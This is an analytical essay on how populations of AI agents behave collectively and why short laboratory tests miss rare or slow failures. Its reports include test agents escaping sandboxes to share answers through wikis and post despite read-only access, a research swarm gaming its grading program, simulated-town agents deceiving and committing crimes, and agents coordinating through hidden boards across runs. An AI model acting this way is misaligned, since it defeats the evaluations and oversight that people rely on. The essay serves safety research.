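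A simple list can also become a hub. In May and June 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI discovered they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and used the wikis to pass one another answers to a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the complete record of edits. Nobody had designed the wikis for these agents or arranged which agents would meet, though the agents all came from one company and weren't serving customers.

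The wikis had no index, so newcomers found pages mainly through the list of recent edits. A page that held a fifth of the last 100 entries had about a one-in-five chance of attracting the next agent. The number of agents who had already written on the page mattered much less. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a recent entry at random. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% in the wikis' actual record.

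A heavy tail can form without any agent preferring popular pages, because writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list of pages, where the next agent is more likely to choose it. Random pairing in a laboratory has no such list, so it would not reproduce this crowding.

Random pairing would also give the wrong picture of conventions. In the naming game, it nearly always brings a population to a single word. On the wiki, when a page's usual wording differed from that of recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Individual pages became fairly consistent but differed from one another, so a researcher who sampled one page could mistake a local habit for a universal one.

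### The DeepMind research swarm

Paglieri and colleagues' swarm at Google DeepMind shows that a shared resource can act as a hub among only 100 agents. The agents worked on 71 conjectures and could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web describe what happened next.

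In the first 57 minutes, the swarm solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a weakness in the grading program that let it get credit for conjectures it hadn't proved. Its false proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them, worked out the method and copied it. Direct messages later helped spread it. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had received credit for the other 34 problems without solving them.

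If agents had been able to tell only one other agent at a time, the number who knew a method could at most have doubled each round. Reaching all 100 agents would have taken at least seven rounds, and reaching a million would take at least 20. A library entry is available to every reader at once, however many there are, and it remains available after the agent that wrote it is gone.

Of the agents with access to the library, nine exploited the weakness without hesitation and five did so after first refusing. Sixty-two never noticed it and kept working on real proofs. The remaining 24 objected, so 63% of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it.

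The objectors lost anyway, because each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. Fourteen cheats were enough to close all the remaining problems. Some of the five converts said they cheated because they had watched others take credit for problems they were still trying to solve. One also decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff, because the library that had spread the method was also full of false proofs that had gone unpunished.

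It also exposed the fraud. One objector audited the library, warned three others privately, filed bug reports and announced a boycott. Another tested the weakness, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Others asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Their reports went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored, and no agent could dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

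The researchers argue that cutting off communication would have removed this scrutiny without preventing the cheating. It would not have stopped the first agent, which found the weakness by itself, but without the library fewer agents would probably have copied it. According to The Next Web, the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it doesn't seem to have been a fluke. It is unknown how often it would happen with other models, or where false proofs carry a real penalty.

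Hubs are also good places to stop a contagion. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.01, removing the 1% of agents with 308 contacts would raise the threshold to about 0.19, so a behaviour spreading at 0.05 would die out. In the DeepMind swarm, one moderator with permission to delete false proofs and reopen problems could have done more than 24 objectors who lacked that permission.

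## Slow processes that short simulations do not reach

Cheating took over the DeepMind swarm in 27 minutes, well within the length of an ordinary experiment. Other collective changes take weeks or years. Agents accumulate memories, owners replace agents that disappoint them, developers train new models on text written by older agents, and platforms and governments change their rules. A population that has settled on one opinion may also drift away from it by chance after a very long time.

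Researchers can speed up some of these processes in a laboratory, depending on what has to happen before the next cycle can begin.

| Process | What completes a cycle | Can a laboratory speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating memory | An agent acts and stores the result | Yes |
| Turnover and selection | One agent takes another's place | Yes if agents decide, no if owners or budgets do |
| Retraining on agents' output | A developer releases a new model | Only with small substitute models |
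| Institutional change | A vote, a court ruling or a new platform rule | Yes if agents vote, no if people do |
| Escape from a stable state | By chance, many agents go against the majority | Yes, but this hardly helps with large populations |

### Agent speed and human speed

Some loops involve only agents. For example, one agent writes a message, another reads it and acts, and the first remembers the result. Only computing power and money limit the speed of such a loop, so a laboratory that can pay for the model calls can run months of interaction in days.

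Other loops depend on a person, a court, a budget or a model release, and faster agents barely shorten them. Suppose agents finish their part of a cycle in one day and people then take 30 days to respond. Running the agents 100 times faster cuts the cycle from 31 days to just over 30. If agents did all 31 days of work, the same speed-up would cut the cycle to under eight hours.

How long selection takes depends on how often agents are copied or reviewed. Suppose 1% of agents have a harmful habit that makes others more likely to keep or copy them, so that the ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it grows by 5% each cycle. The habit reaches half the population after about 94 cycles. That takes about four days if agents copy successful neighbours every hour, but nearly eight years if owners review their agents once a month.

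Retraining is slower still, because a developer has to collect the agents' text, train a model on it and release the model, and customers then have to switch. Even if the ratio of agents with a preference to agents without it grew by half with every release, the preference would need more than 11 releases to go from 1% to 50% of agents. At two releases a year, that is over five years. Researchers can retrain a small model every few hours, but the result may not carry over to the large models that companies deploy.

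Researchers can also have models play the people, which removes the wait but introduces the errors that simulated customers make. Pricing algorithms in a simulated market can change prices as fast as the computer allows, but in a real market they have to wait for customers to respond to each price. The best way to observe human-speed loops is through records that span years, such as those left by Wikipedia's editing bots.

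### Errors and drift

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to make errors. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step would have a 47% chance of at least one error in 64 steps and a 99.8% chance in 640. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the task state that single agents implied with the true state, and found that errors cluster instead of occurring independently. Longer tasks allowed larger clusters, and agents often kept taking individually valid actions after losing track of the task as a whole.

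The same study also found, more reassuringly, that agents' false beliefs in simulated household tasks were shallow and that the agents could recover from them. The tasks were finite, which limited how large a cluster of errors could become. A deployed agent that carries its notes from one job to the next has no such limit, though its owner may step in.

Deployed agents can drift within a week. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents during the site's first month and scored how closely their posts and comments matched their profile descriptions. For agents active for at least seven days, the average score fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The latter figure is a running average that includes the first day, so later posts and comments matched even less well.

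The match was weak from the start, since content paired with another agent's description had a median score of 0.491. Memory may not have caused the decline. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 automated posts for a cryptocurrency-token scheme, and such spam would lower the scores of the agents that posted it.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World ran for 15 days, far longer than most experiments on groups of language-model agents. Each agent began with three credits. Its energy drained constantly, and it had to spend credits to recharge or it would die. Agents earned credits by pitching their achievements to the others, who voted on the grants. The rules prohibited assault, theft and arson, but every agent had tools for all three. A proposal with 70% support could amend the town's constitution, or create or remove an agent.

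Akkil and colleagues report the survivors, deceptions and new laws in their paper, and the crime totals in a company post. They confirmed deceptions by checking agents' claims against the simulation's records. The last two columns count actions that a language model flagged as violations. These counts include false alarms, but they are the only daily figures available.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New constitutional articles | Flags by day 7 | Flags by the end |
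|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 | 127 | 600 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 | 414 | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

In the Grok town, assaults and arson began within hours, and according to the paper all the agents were dead within four days. GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they never voted and also died out. Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. Institutions run by agents can evidently change very quickly, but humans mostly control the platforms and laws that govern deployed agents.

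The study provides little evidence about turnover, because no town gained a resident. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a new agent called Lux and published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared.

### The mixed town

Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown by agent. The Grok agents offended in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. A Claude agent called Kade committed no offences in the Claude town, but in the mixed town a Gemini agent, Flora, burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice.

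Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. In Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve*, Akkil also says that agents tended to repeat acts done to them, from hugs to crimes, within the next hour. Kade's retaliation fits that account and could not have happened in a town where no agents burned houses.

The evidence for a general effect is thin, however. The third Gemini agent committed only three offences, so the model alone does not explain the behaviour of the other two. Each agent also had a role, and some roles encouraged trouble. The prompt for the "intel specialist", played by a Grok agent, included "Take what you can", while the "community anchor", played by a Claude agent, was to build traditions. Because the mixed town used only one assignment of models to roles, its results cannot separate the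 influence of neighbours from that of particular pairings of model and role.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run, after 8 April according to the company's post. The paper attributes this to saturation or growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died around the same time.

### Could the first week have predicted the rest?

Akkil and colleagues write that the towns' outcomes diverged visibly within the first week and that each town's final label was essentially fixed by then. If so, a week-long experiment could replace a much longer one.

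This is true of three towns. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had no flagged actions after the first week because their agents had died or stopped acting, so there was nothing left to predict. Violations in the Gemini town rose fairly steadily throughout.

The other two towns count against the claim. The Claude town had no flagged actions until the tenth day, and all 18 of its confirmed deceptions came after that. In nearly all of them, an agent that still had credits pleaded poverty to get more. A week-long run would have recorded no crime or deception in this town, which ended with more confirmed deceptions than any other. The mixed town, which is the most like a deployed ecosystem, had 162 flagged actions on the eleventh day, more than in the first seven days combined.

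The labels are too loose to test a forecast. The paper defines collapse as losing more than half of the starting agents, but it labels the mixed town "complexity" even though that town lost more than half of its agents. It labels the GPT-5-mini town dysfunctional, a category that requires an intact population, although every agent there died. The researchers also assigned the labels after the runs, when they knew how each town had ended.

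The figures come from a single run per town, and the researchers don't report how many repeat runs they did or what those runs showed. Ten agents that constantly influence one another are also closer to one observation than to ten independent ones. The published counts disagree in places. For the mixed town, the post gives 352 crimes and the paper gives 237 offences.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in finding that unverified agents drift. It sells agent systems that it advertises as verified and governed, and it concludes in its post that formally verified safety architectures must become a foundation of autonomous AI. The company has released prompts and logs, so others can check the work. The study is good evidence that new kinds of misconduct can appear in the second week, but it gives little support for predicting them from the first. Ravi Kokku, a co-founder of the company, asked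 in Shaastra how anyone will know whether agents are drifting after six months, which a 15-day run is too short to show.

### When a population holds an opinion its members disfavour

Some outcomes depend on a population's starting state, and a population that starts in a bad state may stay in it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly political or social. Each group had 50 copies of one model, without memories. As in the 2024 majority-following experiments, each agent chose an opinion after seeing everyone else's. A program randomly picked which agent would choose next.

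Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents didn't get stuck with their starting majority on the gender question either.

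The chance that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same curve as in 2024, with one new term, h:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Again, m is the first opinion's lead as a share of all agents, β is the majority force, and h is the model's bias, which is positive when it favours the first opinion. The population can settle where agents' choices reproduce the current balance of opinion on average, which means m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With a strong majority force and a small bias, this equation has two stable solutions, one for each opinion. The solution that goes against the bias is a metastable state, which persists for a long time though it isn't the favoured one.

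As the bias grows, the metastable state weakens and then vanishes. It exists only if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.2 the limit is about 0.05, and at β = 2 it is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, the researchers took 20 pairs per model and started ten groups on each with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

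De Marzo and colleagues call the metastable states misaligned, meaning only that a population holds an opinion its members would not have reached from an even split. Neither answer on the gender question is a safety failure. The agents had no task, no arguments to weigh and nothing at stake. Five versions of the prompt all produced the same curve, but with somewhat different values of β and h, so rewording the prompt can move a pair across the boundary.

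The researchers also measured the curve with lists of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, for three models and three opinion pairs, and its shape held. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly with size, unlike that of most models in the 2024 experiments, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups should therefore be at least as easy to trap. But these checks measure how one agent responds to a longer list, not how long a population stays trapped. The paper's statement that such states can persist indefinitely holds only for an infinitely large population.

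### Why the lifetime grows exponentially

The number of agents holding the first opinion rises by one when the program picks a supporter of the second, with probability (1 − m)/2, and that agent switches, with probability P(m). It falls by one when the program picks a supporter of the first, with probability (1 + m)/2, and that agent switches, with probability 1 − P(m). Since P/(1 − P) = e^(2β(m + h)), a rise is more likely than a fall by the factor

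r(m) = [(1 − m)/(1 + m)] × e^(2β(m + h)).

Take the unbiased case, h = 0, and a population settled on the first opinion at m = m\*, where rises and falls balance. Anywhere between m\* and an even split, r(m) is greater than 1, so the population tends to return to m\*. To lose its majority it has to make Nm\*/2 more falls than rises, against the odds at each step. Comparing each path with its reverse, as in the random walk, shows that the way out is less likely than the way back by the product of all the factors r(m) along it. The logarithm of that product is close to NΔ, where

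Δ = ∫ [βm − artanh(m)] dm = −½βm\*² − ½ ln(1 − m\*²),

with the integral running from 0 to m\*. Δ is the barrier per agent. It depends on β but not on N, so the expected lifetime grows in proportion to e^(NΔ).

At β = 1.2, m\* is about 0.66, so 83% of agents hold the majority opinion, and the barrier is about 0.024. The table gives the factor e^(NΔ) for this majority force and two stronger ones.

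| β | Barrier per agent | 10 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.024 | 1.3 | 3 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 3 | 300 | 10^50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 26 | 10^7 | Over 10^141 |

Multiplying these factors by a number of rounds gives a lifetime, where a round gives each agent one choice on average. At β = 1.2, a group of 50 loses its majority after roughly 50 rounds, or 2,500 model calls, which takes less than an hour at one call a second. A population of 1,000 would take hundreds of billions of rounds, or more than 10,000 years at one round a second.

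Small groups can therefore escape within hours from a state that would hold a large population permanently. A researcher who watched 50 agents abandon a bad convention might conclude that such conventions correct themselves. If the majority force were stronger, even 50 agents would keep the convention, while ten might still abandon it.

If the agents slightly favour the other opinion, with a bias of 0.02 at β = 1.2, the barrier drops to about 0.010 and the factor for 1,000 agents falls from 30 billion to about 30,000.

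The exponential law has long been known in physics. The formula for P(m) also describes the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom is influenced by the average of all the others. *Mixing Phases and Metastability for the Glauber Dynamics* (2024) credits Griffiths, Weng and Langer with proving the exponential growth in 1966. *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) gives an exponent for β just above 1 that matches a barrier of ¾(β − 1)² per agent.

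The law can hold even when agents don't all see each other. Bovier, Marello and Pulvirenti (2019), in *Metastability for the dilute Curie-Weiss model with Glauber dynamics*, linked each pair of units with a fixed probability and showed that the exit time stays close to that of the fully connected model. But in such a network, the number of contacts each unit has grows in proportion to the population, which is unlikely for deployed agents.

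A trapped population also gives no sign that its state is temporary. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) shows that a population confined to one side settles quickly, in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than N. After that, it looks equally stable however long it will stay there.

### Why faster agents hardly help

Chance escape is an agent-only loop, so a laboratory can speed it up. But the time to escape grows exponentially with population size, so the speedup helps little. At β = 1.2, running agents 100 times faster lets researchers observe an escape in a population only about 190 agents larger.

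Other slow processes are more manageable. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), agents with no preference among K options drift into agreement by copying one another. Agreement, measured on a scale from 1/K to 1, grows as

U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) exp[−α²t/(bN²)],

where t counts interactions, α is how far an agent shifts after each message and b is the size of the message. The time needed grows with N². Going from 50 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by 400, and a 100-fold speed-up brings a population ten times larger within reach.

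It is hard to measure how a process slows with size when some runs don't finish. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that its estimate of how fast agreement time grows with population size N is a lower bound, because runs that had not reached full agreement by the time limit would have raised it. The bias is probably worst in the largest populations, where runs are least likely to finish.

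### Stubborn minorities and common shocks

A population can also leave a metastable state because something pushes it out. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents that favoured gender self-identification. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents also shifted a group of 50, but the group returned to its original opinion after they left.

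The researchers then varied the number of stubborn agents gradually, from 30 on one side, through none, to 30 on the other and back. With the same number present, the group's opinion depended on which side had been stronger before, an effect physicists call hysteresis. The agents had no memories, so the past could affect them only through the current distribution of opinions. The group had only 50 steps to settle after each change. Longer waits might have reduced the difference between the two directions by giving the group more time to switch opinion by chance.

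For some opinion pairs, a number of stubborn agents less than 10% of the number of ordinary ones was enough to change the group's opinion. The threshold is a proportion, so changing the opinion of a million agents could take tens of thousands of stubborn ones. But agents respond to the opinions they see, and a small group that posts constantly can look like a large one.

Stubborn agents don't always persuade the others. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn moved the population's average opinion by at most 0.15. Instead, the stubborn agents prevented agreement, and with one small model the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. This is compatible with the finding that stubborn agents can win over a population, because 10% is below the tipping point for many models and opinions. Whether a few stubborn agents win over a population or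 only divide it may therefore depend on the model and the opinion.

The very long lifetimes in the table also assume that agents make random choices independently, which makes it extremely unlikely that many of them will lapse at once. But deployed copies of one model can all change at once, for example when they receive the same update. At β = 1.2, an update that gave every agent a bias of 0.05 towards the other opinion would remove the barrier, whether there were 1,000 agents or a million.

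## Failures too rare to appear in a laboratory

A two-week experiment may never include an update that pushes every agent the same way. Other failures are missing from laboratory records because they are improbable in any single interaction. Suppose a failure has a one in ten million (10^−7) chance of occurring in each interaction. A laboratory run of 100,000 interactions has about a 1% chance of showing it at least once, while a deployed ecosystem with a billion interactions a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

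Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur often enough to matter once the public uses a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service with a million queries a day and one harmful output per million queries. It would average one harmful output a day, although about 37% of days would have none.

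### What a clean run rules out

If a failure has probability p per trial, the chance that n independent trials all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such experiments would show no failures, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

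| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A run of 100,000 interactions without a failure is therefore compatible with 30,000 failures a day in deployment. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the run can't show that.

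Even this bound is too optimistic for most experiments on groups, because agents that read each other's messages do not provide independent trials. If a failure depends on how a whole run develops, each run counts as one trial. Fifty runs without a failure therefore leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate per run, however many interactions each run contained.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes direct testing on a much larger scale. The company takes past conversations, has a new model write the next response, and counts 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour with that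 frequency would occur 5,000 times a day. The main test also covers one response from one model at a time, so it can't detect failures that arise from interactions between agents.

### Rare combinations

Failures that require a particular combination of agents are even harder to catch. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and a million form about 5 × 10^11. The larger population has about 33,000 times as many agents but more than a billion times as many pairs.

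Suppose a failure occurs only when an agent with one unusual configuration meets an agent with another, and each configuration is found in one agent in 10,000. A random sample of 30 agents would include both configurations about nine times in a million. A population of a million would have about 100 agents of each kind, and therefore about 10,000 pairs that could produce the failure.

Most of those pairs will never meet. If each agent deals with ten others, a million agents have only 5 million active pairs, one in 100,000 of all possible pairs. An average of 0.1 dangerous pairs would be in contact at any time. If the agents changed all their partners every day, a dangerous meeting would still happen about once every ten days. The number of possible pairs therefore exaggerates the risk, but a test of 30 agents that found no trouble would make the system look safer than it is.

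### Shared causes and cascades

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same situation. Take two hypothetical populations that both average 100 failures a day. In the first, failures are independent, and nearly every day has between 70 and 130. In the second, a trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000 makes 100,000 agents fail together. The second population would have about a 69% chance of going a year without a failure. Its billions of failure-free interactions would be poor evidence of safety, because the trigger either occurs or doesn't on a given day, so a year provides only 365 independent trials.

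Anderson suggests that such a trigger might come from a shared environment. Many agents work in the same code repository or read the same popular website, and one feature of that repository or site could make all of them misbehave. Agents might also spread misbehaviour among themselves, although Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this risk easy to reduce at present. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents could fail at the same time as they do, so Anderson recommends monitors that run on different models, ideally from another family.

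Reactions between agents can also turn one failure into many. If each failure sets off R others on average, and R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failure sets off R others on average, the average cascade contains two failures at R = 0.5 and 100 at R = 0.99. Individual cascades vary widely in size. In a standard branching model, where the number of failures each one sets off is random and Poisson-distributed, the chance at R = 1 that a cascade reaches at least s agents is about 0.8/√s, provided that s is small compared with the population. That chance is about 8% for 100 agents and 0.8% for 10,000.

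The damage is therefore heavy-tailed. Among cascades of up to 10,000 agents, the roughly 7% that reach at least 100 agents account for about 90% of failures. A laboratory with 30 agents can't produce a cascade that large. If a cascade reaches all 30, researchers can't tell whether, in a larger population, it would have stopped at 40 or gone on to 4,000. No one knows how close deployed agents come to R = 1.

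### Crashes that last a second

Stock markets have a much longer record of programs reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission attributes a large part of this flash crash to a program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Researchers still dispute how much the program contributed, but if the report's account is right, nobody could have found this failure by testing the program alone.

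A single crash is weak evidence of how often crashes happen. If a market has one crash in ten years, the 95% range for its long-run rate extends from about one every 400 years to more than one every two years.

Smaller events are common enough to count. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, about 14 per trading day. According to Gizmodo's account of the work, the price had to move in one direction at least ten times in a row and change by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The events became more common as their duration fell below human reaction times. The researchers took this as a sign of an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines only. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots*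 (2013), Johnson blames crowds of algorithms that adopt the same behaviour and attack the same part of the market.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) casts some doubt on that explanation. It studied 100 heavily traded US stocks and found that the largest price jumps tended to follow small volumes of trading, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began. It concludes that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders, which people as well as algorithms can create. If that is right, a simulated market could provoke these events by withdrawing orders, without waiting for a crowd of algorithms to form.

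The same data show how easily a short study can miss such events or overstate how common they are. In 2014 the 100 stocks had 526 events, or one per stock every 48 trading days. If the events had been independent, a researcher who watched one typical stock for a month would have had about a 65% chance of seeing none. The events cluster, so the actual chance was probably higher. In 2021 there were 1,461 events, and about a third of them (492) fell on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. American Airlines alone had 444 that day.

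### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Researchers can estimate the rate of a rare failure in several ways without waiting for it to happen. Nearly all the work applying these methods to language models has been on single models answering single prompts, so using them for populations of agents is still mostly a proposal.

A prompt that usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

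Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance a query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred queries and use the worst ones to predict the worst query in a much larger deployment. The prediction relies on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tails of very different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

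ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

In practice, −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the worst query in 100,000 should elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

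Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have missed very badly. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions were far more accurate, with an average error of about 15%.

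The method assumes that the tail keeps its shape and that deployment brings more of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they did not test it beyond a thousandfold increase, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. A change in the kind of query may be the greater danger, because small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, and agents that rewrite each other's instructions produce paraphrases all the time. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, one version raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3.

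### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling takes a different route. Researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model produces an output x with probability P(x) and the altered one with probability Q(x), the failure rate of the original is the average, over outputs of the altered model, of

P(x)/Q(x) if x is a failure, and 0 otherwise.

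Suppose the altered model fails 10% of the time, and each of its failures is 100,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.1 × 10^−5, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

Angell and colleagues make models less safe by adding a vector to their internal activations. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model instead, and reach probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, they needed over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including training. But they tested only two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and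 most of the events were the appearance of a particular word fragment in a short text. They chose such events because they could check the true probabilities independently.

An altered model can also give a precise estimate that is badly wrong. Suppose agents can leak a password in two ways, one with probability 10^−8 and the other with probability 10^−6. If the altered model leaks it only in the rarer way, repeated estimates will agree on 10^−8, which is about 100 times too low. Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and add that importance sampling will probably not work if nobody can find an example of the failure. They also tried extrapolating from a model's internal activations, which needs no example, but this was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests.

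The correction is harder with many agents because it multiplies the ratios from every agent's steps. If 100 agents take 100 steps each and the ratio averages 1.001 per step, the product is about 22,000. Tiny differences between the original and altered models can therefore let a few runs dominate the estimate. Importance sampling also requires the models' probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, let alone for a mixture from several vendors.

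### Reaching the failure in stages

Splitting avoids altering the model. It expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. If a harmful trick has to spread through eight stages, and has a 10% chance of reaching each one from the one before, the probability of failure is 10^−8. Researchers can run 1,000 copies of a simulation, keep the 10% that reach the first stage, make new copies from those saved states, and repeat. Eight rounds take 8,000 partial runs, whereas direct sampling would need 100 million full runs to see the failure once on average.

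Splitting suits groups of agents fairly well, since researchers can save the state of a simulated town and restart it many times. It can also work with models when outsiders can see only their outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to study excessively long responses, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generated the prompts by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

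Splitting needs a score that rises as the failure approaches. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that designing this score by hand requires detailed knowledge of the failure, and proposes learning it from data instead. Response length is an obvious score. For a town of agents, the number that have adopted a trick might work, but a failure that happens without warning has no intermediate stages to score.

### Failures that nobody has defined

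All these estimates start with a definition of the failure, whether it is a word, a judge's verdict or a threshold on a score. A broad definition, such as "an agent gains credit for work it has not done", covers more unexpected failures, but the judge still has to recognise them. OpenAI's replayed conversations can reveal failures that nobody has named, and would have shown before release that a model was using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. However, replaying conversations reveals only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. Rare-event methods work for much rarer failures, but only those that researchers already have in mind.

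Several multi-agent incidents in 2026 involved behaviour that earlier tests had not been designed to look for. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared their hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson also reports that during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. In the wiki incident, according to Clark, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

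Testing a single agent might have revealed that it was willing to cheat, but not how one agent's misconduct would encourage another's. The incidents also show why evaluators can't assume that runs are independent. If agents share answers across 1,000 runs, evaluators who count those runs as independent trials will set the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

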